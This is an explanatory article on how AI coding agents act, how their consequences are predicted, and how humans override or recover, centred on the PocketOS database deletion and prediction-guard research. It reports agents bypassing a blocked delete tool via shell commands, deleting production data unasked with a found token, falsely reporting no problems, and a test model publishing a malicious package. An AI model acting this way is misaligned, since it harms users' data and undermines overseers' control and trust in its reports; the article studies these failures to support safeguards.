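# AI agent actions: predicting their consequences, and whether override and recovery work

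## How an AI agent acts and where a mistake can be caught

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal by repeatedly choosing actions and reading their results. Whereas a chatbot only produces text, an agent also edits files, runs programs, queries databases, sends messages and uses other companies' services, often with the access rights of the person who started it. Coding agents are currently the most widely used kind, and products such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor have millions of users.

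Only some of the changes that AI agents make are easy to undo. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026, including wiped drives, overwritten source code and leaked credentials. The reports show what kinds of harm occur but not how often, since few people report a session that went well. Developers and users try to catch mistakes by predicting what an action will do, asking a person to approve it, or stopping the agent while it runs, and they try to repair any damage afterwards. The points at which they can step in depend on how an agent's actions come about.

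### The agent loop

An AI agent consists of a model, which generates text, and a harness, the program that carries out the model's requests and applies permission rules. The model can act only by producing a tool call, a structured request for one action, such as running a shell command (an instruction to the computer's operating system), querying a database or sending an email. It cannot delete a file, for example, unless the harness carries out the request.

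The cycle is much the same across products. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, sets it out for OpenAI's coding agent, and Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* does so for Claude Code:

1. The harness assembles a prompt from the user's request, the standing instructions, the list of available tools and the conversation so far, and sends it to the model.
2. The model generates either a final answer or one or more tool calls.
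3. The harness checks each call against its permission rules. It may allow the call, refuse it, or pause and ask the user.
4. The harness runs the call and adds the output to the prompt.
5. The model receives the longer prompt and generates its next step. The cycle ends when the model produces a message with no tool call in it.

In an example from Anthropic, a user asks an agent to fix some failing tests. The agent runs the tests and gets three failures, reads the two relevant files, edits one, runs the tests again, and reports that they all pass. This takes three rounds of tool calls and a final message. Longer tasks can take hundreds of rounds.

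The check in step 3 is the last point on the user's machine where anything can block an action before it happens. The loop continues after a refusal. The model receives the refusal as the result of its call and, according to Anthropic, typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed. The new approach may be another way of carrying out the blocked action. Zhong and colleagues found reports of agents that were blocked from using the harness's own delete tool and then deleted the files with a shell command.

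### Reading and changing

A state-changing action alters something outside the model. Editing a file, sending an email and deleting a database record all change state, while listing a folder or searching the web only reads information. Harnesses already treat the two kinds of action differently. For example, Claude Code can run several reading calls at once but runs state-changing calls one at a time so that they do not conflict.

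The two are not always easy to tell apart, though some interfaces label them. GraphQL, a language for sending requests to online services, separates queries from mutations, and under the rules in GraphQL's *Mutations*, only mutations may have side effects. But renaming a storage volume and destroying it are both mutations, so the label does not distinguish a trivial change from a disastrous one. The Model Context Protocol (2026), a standard for connecting agents to outside tools, lets a tool's developer label it as read-only or destructive. A tool without labels counts as potentially destructive. The protocol's maintainers say the labels are only hints, because a dishonest developer can label a tool read-only and have it delete files anyway.

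Shell commands are even harder, since a single shell tool can start almost any program on the machine. Zhong and colleagues describe a project in which one malicious component causes an ordinary build command to silently read the user's private login key and change the user's settings. Someone approving the command would see nothing unusual in its text.

Reading can also cause harm. The model can include anything it has read in a later tool call, and a password left in a stray file gives the agent access it didn't have before. The PocketOS deletion depended on access gained this way.

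### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS is a start-up whose software car-rental firms use to manage reservations, payments, customers and vehicles. On Friday 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the start-up's production database, the live one those firms depended on. The founder, Jer Crane, published the fullest account the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Railway, which hosted the database, responded on 28 April in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, written by its employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab.

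According to Crane, the agent was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a test copy of the software where errors should not reach customers. It ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, the unit of storage that holds a database at Railway. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. The agent looked for an API token (a string of characters that works as a key to an online service), found one in a file unrelated to the task, and sent Railway a short request to delete the volume, which held production data. Railway's system ran the deletion immediately, without requiring confirmation, and the whole incident took nine seconds.

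Crane and Railway disagree about whether every Railway token gives unlimited access. Crane, who had created this one to add and remove web domains and did not know it could do anything else, wrote that they all do. Abdelwahab agrees that this token had account-wide access, the broadest Railway offers, but lists narrower tokens limited to a workspace, a project or an environment, and concedes that Railway's token-creation process did not make the choice obvious. Both accounts agree that a token made for a minor job could destroy the live database. A narrower token might not have prevented the deletion, because the limits Abdelwahab describes for project tokens concern where the holder may act. A token for managing domains in the production environment might still have been able to delete a volume there.

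Crane at first reported that the backups had gone as well. That was a reasonable conclusion, since Railway's *Backups* documentation includes the caveat "Wiping a volume deletes all backups". PocketOS restored the newest copy Crane could find, which was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers were arriving at the rental firms for cars, and the firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping to reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover anything.

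Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reproduces a message from Crane, dated 27 April, announcing that Railway had recovered the data, and reports that the restoration was apparently complete. According to Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, both said the work took about 30 minutes, measured from when the two made contact, not from the deletion. Abdelwahab explains that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable in Railway's dashboard, and that Railway also keeps off-site copies of its customers' data in case of disaster. Neither Abdelwahab nor Cooper specifies which copy was used to restore the database.

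Crane also asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. It generated a list of the rules it had broken and a statement that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* cautions against taking this reply for understanding. That seems right, because the reply is a plausible explanation written after the event, and nobody can confirm from it what led the model to make the call.

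### Three levels of consequence

Anyone predicting what an action will do must specify which kind of consequence they mean, because a prediction can be right about one kind and badly wrong about another. The most immediate consequence is the reply, which is the next message on the screen and also what the model receives. The second is the change to the files, database or account. The third is the later effects on people and other systems.

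A later case at Railway shows that someone can correctly predict an API's reply and still not know whether the data exists. After the PocketOS deletion, Railway changed its API to keep deleted volumes recoverable for 48 hours. In August 2026 a customer, meirelon, complained in *Detached volumes can't be deleted* that the deletion request returned "true" but the volume stayed in the list. The customer thought the deletion had failed and kept trying, but each deletion had worked, and Railway was holding the data for the 48 hours before removing it.

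The same gap can hide damage. In one of the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, an agent wrote "No problems occurred" right after erasing a file. Of the reports that recorded how the agent reacted to the harm, 68% described it carrying on as if nothing had gone wrong. Somebody had to notice each problem and write it up, so this share is a poor guide to ordinary sessions. Still, an agent's own closing message is probably weak evidence about the state of the system.

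The later effects at PocketOS spread beyond the database. Rental firms did emergency manual work on a Saturday. Newer customers were missing from the restored three-month-old copy but remained in the records of Stripe, the payment company, which kept billing them. These are released effects, meaning effects that have reached people or systems the operator does not control. Railway eventually recovered PocketOS's data, but this could not undo the disruption to the rental firms.

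### Where each safeguard could have acted

Prediction means working out what an action will do before it runs. Anything that does this is a world model, whether a separately trained model or a hand-built simulator. Self-simulation is when the agent itself writes out what it expects to happen. At PocketOS, the agent could have used prediction before it sent the request, because the main facts were available. Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* carried the warning "This will permanently delete the volume and all its data", and described read-only requests for looking up a project's volumes. Eleven days earlier, another customer had deleted the wrong production volume through the same API (antjanlaban, 2026, *Postgress volume lost*). A Railway employee replied in the public thread that such deletions were immediate and that the 48-hour recovery period applied only to the dashboard.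 The loss of the volume was therefore foreseeable, although the documentation was much less help in predicting the trouble at the rental counters.

A trial run replaces some of the guesswork by carrying out or previewing an action without affecting the real system, for instance on a copy. Staging here means holding changes apart from the real system until someone commits them, which differs from the sense in PocketOS's "staging environment". Railway's dashboard already staged many changes and displayed them for review before they took effect, but the agent bypassed that review by sending its request straight to the API.

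A confirmation request is a pause in which a person approves or rejects an action. Cursor could have shown one before the command left Crane's machine, or Railway could have required one before the deletion ran. Crane does not say which approval setting Cursor was using, but does say that Cursor's standing instructions and the project's own rules warned against destructive commands. Such rules enter the loop at step 1 as part of the prompt, and the model can fail to follow them. Crane now wants hosting companies to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete alone, and suggests typing the volume's name or answering a text message. The text message is stronger, because an agent that can look up a volume's name can also type it. The person answering it would still have to notice the danger, and the PocketOS request identified the volume only by a string of letters and digits.

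A checking model is a second model that approves or blocks actions in place of a person. Cursor has since introduced one in its *Auto-review Run Mode*. Calls on an approved list run immediately, and other calls run inside a restricted area of the machine if they can. The rest go to the checking model, which can allow the call, look for another approach or ask the user. Cursor describes the mode as best-effort and "not a security boundary".

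To override a running agent is to stop it, correct it or take over from it. In Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, pressing the Escape key cancels the tool call in progress. Someone watching the PocketOS agent could have stopped it while it searched unrelated files for a key. Once the request had reached Railway, cancelling the command on Crane's machine would probably have had no effect. Overriding the agent after the deletion could still have been worthwhile because, as Abdelwahab observes, an agent that has made a mistake tends to keep going and sometimes makes things worse.

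Rollback returns a system to an earlier state using a snapshot, a copy of the system saved at that moment. It works only if the snapshot survives the action that caused the damage. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it, but Anthropic warns that this cannot cover databases, online services or software already released to users. PocketOS rolled back twice, first to its three-month-old copy and then to the data Railway recovered.

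A compensating action is a new action meant to offset an earlier one, such as a refund. Rebuilding the bookings from payment records and emails was partly compensation, because it replaced lost records without returning the database to an earlier state. A rental firm that gave a discount to a customer who had waited for an hour would also be compensating, since restoring a backup could not undo the wait. An action is irreversible when its effects can be neither undone nor adequately compensated for. By that definition, the deletion of the database itself turned out to be reversible, although Railway's documentation described it as permanent and PocketOS spent a weekend believing that three months of records might be lost.

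## How well models predict what an action will do

Researchers test world models either by comparing their predictions with what happened or by checking whether agents do better with the predictions than without them. The second kind of result is easy to misread, because agents can improve for reasons that have little to do with how accurate the predictions are.

### What a world model estimates

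A world model estimates P(*o′* | *s*, *a*), the probability of each possible next observation *o′* given the current state of the environment, *s*, and the action being considered, *a*. For a shell command, the state could be everything stored on the disk, and the observation is the text that appears in the terminal afterwards.

An agent rarely has the full state, so in practice the model estimates P(*o′* | *h*, *a*), where *h* is the history of the agent's earlier actions and the replies to them. This history can omit a decisive fact. If nothing the agent has read links a storage volume to the production database, the agent can't know for certain what deleting the volume would destroy, however good the model is at prediction.

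Language models can serve as world models because they already generate continuations of text. The Qwen team (2026) trained models specifically for this purpose in *Qwen-AgentWorld*. Each model receives a description of the environment, the history and the new action, then writes out a single predicted observation in full. It gives no probabilities, so the output alone does not show how likely the prediction is to be wrong.

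The observation is also only the reply, which is the most immediate of the three kinds of consequence. A model can predict the reply correctly without predicting what happens to the data or to the people who rely on it.

### Planning by looking ahead

Agents can use a world model to choose between actions. WebDreamer, an agent for websites that Gu, Zhang and colleagues introduced in *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (2024), does this with a language model that imagines the result of each option:

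1. The model proposes several candidate actions, such as clicking different links on a page.
2. For each candidate, it writes a description of what the website would show next.
3. It rates each candidate by how far the imagined result would advance the task.
4. The agent carries out the candidate with the highest rating, reads the real result and starts again.

The main alternative to prediction is tree search, in which the agent takes actions and backtracks when they don't help. This is often impractical on real websites because the agent can't always return to the earlier state. Gu and colleagues found that WebDreamer was competitive with tree search and four to five times more efficient.

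WebDreamer raised GPT-4o's success rate on a set of web tasks from 26.0% to 37.0%, a result that Chen and Chen (2026) cite in *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents*. This shows that the whole procedure helps, but not that its predictions were accurate, since the procedure also makes the model consider several options and write something about each.

### Scores in realistic environments

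The Qwen team built AgentWorldBench to measure how accurately models predict the reply to an agent's action. They ran five agents on tasks from nine existing benchmarks, recorded the agents' actions and the real replies, and drew 2,170 test items from the recordings. For each item, the model under test receives the history and the agent's next action, then writes the reply it expects. A judge model, GPT-5.2, compares the predicted reply with the real one and rates the prediction from 1 to 5 on each of five dimensions: format, factuality, consistency with earlier steps, realism and quality (roughly, completeness without padding). The score is the average of the five ratings, rescaled to a maximum of 100.

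The larger of the two models the team trained for this task had the best overall score, 58.7. Without that training, GPT-5.4 scored 58.3 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 57.8. The lead is small, and the same team designed the test. These results date from June 2026, and models released since then may do better.

| Environment | What the model predicts | Best score | Model with the best score |
|---|---|---|---|
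| Desktop | Contents of the next screen | 70.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Tools connected through the Model Context Protocol | The tool's response | 70.1 | GPT-5.4 |
| Software engineering | File contents and program output | 68.5 | Qwen-AgentWorld-397B |
| Android phone | Contents of the next screen | 61.7 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Terminal | Text the command prints | 59.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Web browsing | Contents of the next page | 54.7 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
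| Web search | Search results and page text | 37.8 | Qwen-AgentWorld-397B |

Web search is the hardest to predict because the right answer depends on what is on the web that day. Factuality scored lowest of the five dimensions, and it also scored lowest with two other judge models. During the last stage of training, the smaller Qwen model's factuality score rose from 2.03 to 2.26 out of 5, the largest relative gain of the five, but it was still the lowest score.

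A score of 58.7 is an average of partial marks, not the percentage of predictions that were right. A prediction with perfect format and a plausible style can earn many marks while getting the one important fact wrong. The marking is also deliberately lenient about anything the model could not have known. If a command lists a folder that existed before the session began, the judge accepts any reasonable file names. That is a fair way to grade predictions, but someone deciding whether to let an agent delete the folder needs to know which files are in it.

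The team's second set of tests comes closer to measuring how often the models are right. Small programs check one definite point in each prediction, such as whether a command that really failed also fails in the prediction. GPT-5.4 passed 72.9% of these checks on average across the seven environments, Claude Opus 4.6 passed 70.7%, and the larger Qwen model passed 67.1%. In the terminal, GPT-5.4 correctly predicted 88.7% of the errors. That figure covers only commands that did fail, so it doesn't measure how often a model predicts an error that doesn't happen. The models did much worse when the answer depended on a change several steps earlier. In the terminal, none got more than 56.1% of those cases right.

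A separate experiment tested the predictions an agent makes unprompted while it works. The Qwen team gave a smaller model extra training in predicting observations and had it do terminal tasks before and after. They searched its written reasoning for explicit predictions of what the next command would do and compared each one with the real output. The share of correct predictions rose from 69.9% to 78.3% after the training, and the share of tasks completed on the same benchmark rose from 33.3% to 39.6%.

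In one of those tasks, the agent had to get a mail server to accept messages for a mailing list. Before the training, the model wrongly predicted that the server would work out where to send a message before checking whether the recipient existed. The agent kept changing delivery settings until it ran out of time. After the training, it predicted the correct order, added the list's addresses to the table of known recipients, and finished the task.

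The 78.3% figure is the closest of these to a probability of being right, but it covers only the steps where the model chose to write a prediction, which could be easier or harder than the rest. It also combines harmless and destructive commands, so it doesn't show how often the model correctly predicts a deletion.

### Closed and open worlds

How predictable an environment is depends heavily on whether it follows fixed rules. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared five text environments in *From Word to World*. ALFWorld, SciWorld and TextWorld are games with a limited number of objects and rules. The other two are more open. WebShop simulates an online shop with a large, varied catalogue, and StableToolBench imitates the responses of many online services.

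The researchers trained small open models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on tens of thousands of recorded interactions per environment. They counted a prediction as correct only if it matched the real text exactly and correctly indicated whether the task had succeeded. The 7-billion-parameter model got 99.9% of predictions right in ALFWorld, 98.6% in SciWorld, 79.1% in WebShop and 48.9% in StableToolBench. Its score of 70.6% in TextWorld probably understates its ability, because the same situation can have several valid descriptions in that game and only one counts as an exact match.

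Training accounted for most of the difference in accuracy. Claude Sonnet 4.5, given only three examples, scored 77.0% in ALFWorld and 56.7% in WebShop, and matched no StableToolBench response exactly. But exact matching is a harsh standard for long and varied responses. Measured by word overlap, the trained model scored 79.2% on StableToolBench.

The near-perfect results also depended on information that real agents seldom have. In ALFWorld and SciWorld, the researchers gave the world model a full description of the starting state, including things the player could not yet see. The model therefore had something close to *s*, while an agent on a company's servers has only *h*. High accuracy in these games is good evidence that language models can learn rules, but much weaker evidence that they can predict what a command will do on a machine they have only partly explored. Over many steps,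 the trained models' predictions also diverged more from the actual environment in WebShop than in the games.

Li and colleagues then tested whether predictions can prevent irreversible mistakes. In WebShop, checking out ends the task, whether or not the agent has chosen the right product. They let agents simulate the checkout first and go ahead only if the world model predicted success. Claude Sonnet 4.5's success rate rose from 61% to 65% with up to four such checks, but only to 62% with up to fifty. GPT-4o gained more, rising from 29.4% to 36.7% with up to fifty checks. The researchers suggest that repeated checking changes the agent's later behaviour and leads it into situations that the world model predicts less well. Checking before an irreversible step therefore helped, but even the best combination failed at more than a third of the tasks.

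### What agents gain from their own predictions

In WebDreamer, the same language model predicts what actions will do and then rates them. Chen and Chen asked whether simulating outcomes this way gives the model anything it did not already have. They used ALFWorld, a game in which the player does household tasks such as putting a clean mug in a coffee machine. Planning software can find the shortest solution from any position in the game, so they could grade every choice exactly.

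The dataset contains 1,590 decision points with four candidate actions each. One of the four was always impossible at that moment, such as taking an object from a table the agent had already left. Choosing at random would be right about 26% of the time.

A language model rated each candidate action from 1 to 9, and the agent took the one with the highest rating. To avoid ties, the researchers used the average rating Σ *r* · p(*r*), where p(*r*) is the probability that the model assigns to the rating *r*. They varied only the note that accompanied each candidate. The note was the model's own simulation, the true next observation (obtained by trying the action in the game), or a placebo. The placebos were neutral filler text of the same length and simulations swapped between candidates.

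| Note with each candidate | Llama-8B | Qwen-27B | Gemma-31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.7% | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| Filler text | 66.5% | 85.2% | 85.2% |
| Model's own simulation | 66.5% | 85.2% | 85.3% |
| Simulations swapped between candidates | 62.5% | 78.2% | 77.0% |
| True next observation | 78.7% | 93.8% | 93.3% |

The true observations raised the share of correct choices by 8 to 11 points. The models' own simulations changed it by at most 1.2 points, about as much as the filler did. Swapping the simulations lowered accuracy by 5 to 8 points, so the notes did affect the ratings, even though the original ones didn't improve them.

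The main reason is that choosing well depended on knowing whether an action would work at all. Llama-8B, the weakest of the three models, simulated 86% of the impossible actions as if they had succeeded. In one case, the agent was already standing at a garbage can, and the model simulated going there and finding the CD it needed. The game returned "Nothing happens." The two larger models made this error with only about a quarter of the impossible actions. But the ones they identified were mostly those they had already rated last, so the simulation repeated information already in the ratings.

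Llama-8B's accuracy rose by 5.0 points when it received simulations written by Qwen-27B. The same simulations did not help Gemma-31B, which was already about as good as Qwen-27B at recognising impossible actions.

The result was quite different over whole games. Qwen-27B played 134 games in layouts it had not seen before, with at most 40 steps in each. It completed 81.3% of the games when it rated its candidates without notes, 90.3% with its own simulations, and 88.8% with true observations. The last two figures differ by only two games, so the simulated outcomes were about as useful as the real ones.

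Both results can be true because a note can help the agent even if it contains no prediction. Half of the single decisions came from the first three steps of a game, when the agent had little to remember. Later in a game, the useful facts are scattered through a long history. Without notes, the agent often searched the same row of shelves twice. When it simulated going back to a shelf, the simulation repeated what the agent had seen there before, and the share of moves that returned to an old location fell from 39% to 32%. Chen and Chen tested this explanation with a note that only repeated the agent's last observation at each place. This raised the success rate to 87.3%, a gain two thirds as large as the one from self-simulation.

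The simulations contained some sensible guesses about where people keep things. When the agent followed a simulation that placed the missing object somewhere new, the object was there 32% of the time, compared with 16% for first visits in games without notes. Still, about two thirds of those predictions were wrong, even in games that the agent usually won.

The benefit was less clear for Gemma-31B. Self-simulation raised its success rate from 70.9% to 76.9%, but it completed 77.6% of the games when it took its first choice each time, with no ratings or simulations. Self-simulation therefore only made up for the harm the rating step had done.

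This is a small setting to generalise from. ALFWorld is a text game with fixed rules, and the models are open ones with 8 to 31 billion parameters that predicted only one step ahead. Larger models may contain information that they use only when they write it down. Mistakes in the game also do little harm, since an impossible action changes nothing and uses up one step.

Even so, the experiment is a good reason not to treat an agent's written prediction as an independent check. An agent that misidentifies a volume as part of the test environment will probably predict the loss of a test volume. Looking up which service uses the volume would be more useful, because it adds a fact from outside the model.

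### When an earlier step has failed

A prediction can also go wrong because the agent is mistaken about something it has just done. In July 2025 a product manager who posts online as anuraag asked Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent for the terminal, to move the contents of a folder into a new one. According to the user, the command to create the new folder failed, but the agent carried on as though it had worked. On Windows, moving a file to a folder that does not exist can instead give the file the folder's name. The user concluded that each file had taken the same name and overwritten the one before, until almost everything was gone.

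The agent's prediction about the move command would have been correct if the folder had existed. The agent was wrong about the current state, so every prediction that relied on the folder was wrong too. Listing the parent folder before moving anything would have revealed the problem. Models showed the same weakness in AgentWorldBench, where they predicted the immediate result of a command much better than a result that depended on earlier changes.

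### Predictions as warnings

It may be enough for a safeguard to predict whether an action will cause harm, rather than predict the whole next screen. Several research groups have built guards that do this before the action runs. *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that, while setting up a Python project, upgrades the copy of Python that the operating system uses. The project now runs, so the step looks like a success, but other programs on the machine that needed the old version may stop working later.

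SafePred gives a language model the current screen, the proposed action, the task, a list of safety rules and the most recent steps. The model predicts the action's immediate effect on the screen and its longer-term effect on the task, and lists any rules the action would break. If the resulting risk score exceeds a threshold, the agent receives an explanation, revises its plan and proposes another action.

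The researchers tested SafePred with an agent based on GPT-4o. On 100 desktop tasks from the OS-Harm benchmark, the agent followed the rules in 99% of tasks with SafePred, up from 87% without it, and completed 35%, up from 22%. On WASP, where websites contain instructions planted to mislead the agent, compliance rose from 54.8% to 97.6%. HarmonyGuard, a guard that judges actions only by the current situation, reached 93.0% compliance on OS-Harm and 92.9% on WASP. When the researchers had the guards label individual steps as safe or unsafe, SafePred was right 90.6% of the time and HarmonyGuard 89.5%.

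The evidence that SafePred predicts delayed harm is weaker than these totals suggest. Only 44 of the 100 OS-Harm tasks involve a long-term risk, and the agent already followed the rules in 41 of them with no guard. It followed them in all 44 with SafePred, but also with only a general safety instruction in the prompt. The agent did complete more tasks with SafePred than with the instruction. The separate results for short-term risks imply that it completed 11 of the 44 with SafePred, one with only the instruction, and 10 with no guard. The paper lists a 35% completion rate for these tasks with SafePred, but that appears to be the figure for all 100.

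A later comparison found that such guards help some agents and not others. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, tested four models on office-style digital tasks and simulated household tasks. Each model worked without predictions, then with predictions it could request, and then with a guard that blocked actions it predicted would be unsafe.

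On the digital tasks, the blocking guard improved the safety score of all four models. The score rose from 76.8 to 85.1 out of 100 for Qwen3.5-27B and from 64.4 to 74.5 for GLM-5.3-Flash, but GLM-5.3-Flash's task-completion score fell from 85.7 to 77.3. Predictions on request were less useful and lowered the safety scores of these two models. On the household tasks, the blocking guard increased the share of tasks that Gemini-3.7-Flash completed safely from 20.4% to 33.0%, while the other three models did slightly or clearly worse with it. The guard also used about six times as much text processing on the digital tasks and three times as much on the household ones.

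Zhao and colleagues then corrupted the predictions, much as Chen and Chen had done with placebos. Qwen3.5-27B scored 3.5 points higher on safety with irrelevant text than with the real prediction. When they inverted the predictions, the safety score reached 90.1, but the completion score dropped to 13.7. Safety was probably high because an agent whose reasonable actions keep getting blocked has few opportunities to break a rule. A better safety score is therefore weak evidence of accurate prediction unless the agent also finishes its work, and even a correct warning helps only if the agent acts on it.

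The researchers found that overall accuracy was a poor guide to how well models predicted danger. Most steps in a recording are safe, so a model can be right most of the time by predicting safety and still miss many of the dangerous steps. Several models also missed more of the risks when they had to predict beyond the next action.

*PreAct-Bench* (2026) poses a harder problem of the same kind, in which every visible step looks innocent. It contains 1,000 short descriptions of someone doing a task in fields such as academia, law and politics. Half of them lead up to something unethical. In one, a university official publishes admissions criteria, adjusts their weights and discusses which applicants suit which professors, all to favour candidates chosen in advance. The model sees only the steps before the first openly unethical one and must predict how the story ends.

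The main measure is the F1 score, which combines the share of unethical cases that a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. Human judges scored 0.907 on a sample, but the researchers had excluded judges who did very badly. GPT-5.4 scored 0.815. GPT-5-mini had the highest score of any model, 0.852, but it had also generated the stories. Three models built specifically to detect unsafe content scored between 0.18 and 0.26. Half of the cases are unethical, so a program that flagged every case would score 0.667, which is higher than GPT-4o's score of 0.613.

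The miss rates show more clearly how such a monitor would perform in use. GPT-5.4 missed 30.8% of the unethical cases and raised no false alarms in the test. Gemma3-27B missed only 13.9%, but it flagged many innocent cases. The researchers calculated that if 8% of cases were unethical, only 35% of its warnings would be correct. None of the seven models in this part of the study caught at least three quarters of the unethical cases while keeping at least 70% of its warnings correct. Asking models to reason at length before answering often made their results worse. With reasoning switched on, one Qwen model's miss rate rose from 26.8% to 52.3%, and the model tended to judge each step separately or to trust anything that followed an official procedure.

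These stories are about people with a hidden aim, so the results do not transfer directly to accidents like the one at PocketOS, where nobody intended harm. The problem of false alarms does carry over, and it gets worse as harm becomes rarer. The researchers took the 8% figure, a stand-in, from the share of malicious requests that people send to chatbots. If only one case in a hundred were harmful and Gemma3-27B made errors at the same rates, about 6% of its warnings would be correct.

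## What cannot be predicted in advance, and what a trial run settles

Better models will probably make fewer prediction errors of many kinds, but some limits on prediction apply however good the model is. No method can answer every question about what a program will do. An agent may lack a fact that decides the outcome, other people and programs may respond to its actions, and small errors may grow over a series of steps. A trial run helps with some of these limits, but not all.

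### No checker can judge every program

Agents often write scripts and ask the harness to run them. No checker can read every possible script and always report correctly whether running it would ever delete a production database. By Rice's theorem (1953), if a property depends only on what a program does when it runs, and some programs have it while others don't, no procedure can always determine in finite time whether an arbitrary program has it. The theorem doesn't cover properties of the program's text, as *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) points out. A checker can easily tell whether a script contains the word "delete", but a script can destroy data without containing that word.

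A perfect safety checker for scripts is impossible because it could also tell, for every computation, whether it will ever finish, a problem Alan Turing proved unsolvable in 1936. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) shows this with a standard construction, a script that runs any chosen computation to the end and then does something forbidden. The script is safe exactly when the computation never finishes. For example, one such script searches the even numbers from 4 upwards for one that is not the sum of two primes, and does the forbidden thing only if it finds one. Goldbach's conjecture holds that no such number exists. Mathematicians have found no exception below 4 × 10¹⁸ but have no proof, so nobody can currently certify that this very short script is safe.

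A reader can still check a particular script, such as one that copies three named files and stops, by following it to the end. A checker can also avoid approving any dangerous program if it may reject the programs it cannot settle. Linux does this with eBPF, a system for adding small programs to the core of the operating system. Its verifier admits only programs it can prove safe, so it rejects some harmless ones. Such caution can exclude many safe programs. Pérez-Acle went through every possible version of a tiny machine and approved only those containing no forbidden operation. This rule accepted 71.9% of the safe machines with three states but only 47.3% of those with five.

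The hard cases are also rare among programs not designed to be hard. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions and ran them for a limited number of steps to see which misbehaved. Among the longest programs, an 8-step run missed 30.2% of the unsafe ones and a 32-step run missed 0.2%. Runs of 128 steps or more missed none, whatever the program's length. Agents don't write random programs, so these rates don't carry over directly, but they suggest that undecidability matters most when someone writes a program to defeat the checker.

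Harnesses commonly stop a command after a set time. This makes the question answerable, because anyone can run the program for that long in a sandbox, an isolated area where it can do no damage, and watch what it does. Pérez-Acle proves that no checker that is always right can be much faster than such a run on every program. A program can run the checker on itself and then do the opposite of what the checker predicts, so any checker that finishes early is wrong about that program. A check that is always much faster than a sandbox run must therefore sometimes make a mistake or decline to answer.

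Whether a log can confirm that a script follows a rule also depends on how the rule is worded. A log can show that a script broke the rule "never delete a database", but because the rule has no time limit, no log can show that the script will never break it. A log can confirm that a script followed the rule "take a snapshot before the first change", because nothing the script does later can alter that.

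The PocketOS deletion was a single request with a documented effect, so undecidability played no part in it. The problem was that the agent had not established what the volume contained.

### Facts the agent has not seen

The same command can be harmless in a test system and ruinous in production. If both systems have given the agent exactly the same replies so far, its history *h* is the same in both, and any predictor that sees only *h* must make the same forecast for both. The best it can do is weigh the two possibilities:

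P(harm | *h*, *a*) = P(test | *h*) · P(harm | test, *a*) + P(production | *h*) · P(harm | production, *a*)

Suppose the history makes it 95% likely that the agent is on a test system, and its command is harmless there but certain to do damage in production. The chance of harm is then 5%, and more reasoning about the same history can't justify a lower figure. Checking something that differs between the two systems, such as the name of the account that owns the server, could move the chance of harm close to 0% or 100%.

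A new fact helps only if the agent gives it proper weight. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model must break into a fictional company's machine and find secret information. The model was told in its prompt that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, so actions that would have been harmless in a simulation reached real systems.

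Anthropic was most concerned by the incident involving Claude Mythos 5. The model found a document saying that the fictional company's staff would install a certain Python package, but no package of that name existed. It published a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the main public registry for Python packages, and waited for the target to install it. The model needed an email address to open a PyPI account, and it spent much of the session looking for phone numbers, and even money, to get one.

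The tool outputs contained plenty of evidence that the registry was real. When Anthropic later showed each output on its own to separate copies of the model, the copies judged 79% of the outputs likely to come from real systems. During the run, the model's written reasoning clearly treated the evidence as real in only about 1% of steps. In one step, the model noted that the registry's bot protection looked like the real internet. In the next, it wrote that uploading to the real PyPI would be an attack and not acceptable, then concluded that the internet was probably simulated.

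Anthropic also replayed the run from just before the model committed to the upload, changing the evidence each time. The model wrote that the target might be real in about 11% of replays, and in 88% when the signs of a real system were clearer. Even with the clearer signs, it acted outside the test environment about as often as before, in about 45% of replays. When Anthropic added a single line stating that the server was live on the public internet, the model never uploaded by that route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated registry to use instead.

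In another incident, an internal research model did test whether its surroundings were real. It found genuine security certificates, but some replies seemed too fast for a real network, so it concluded that it was inside a sealed copy of the internet. When Anthropic replayed this stage, the model reached the same wrong conclusion 75% of the time.

Anthropic has changed its interpretation of the incidents. Its July report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), attributed them largely to the models' false belief that everything they could reach was part of the exercise. In its September assessment, Anthropic described the reasoning as biased towards finishing the task and conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what they wrote. It remains unclear how closely the written reasoning reflected the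 models' internal processes. Either way, the forecast that nobody would be harmed was based on a false statement in the prompt, and contrary evidence did little to change the models' actions.

These sessions were unusual because the models had instructions to attack something and ran without the safeguards that Anthropic includes with its products. Anthropic thinks similar behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. But people also mislabel environments in ordinary work, and an agent that relies on a wrong label will base every prediction it makes there on that mistake.

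### People and programs that respond

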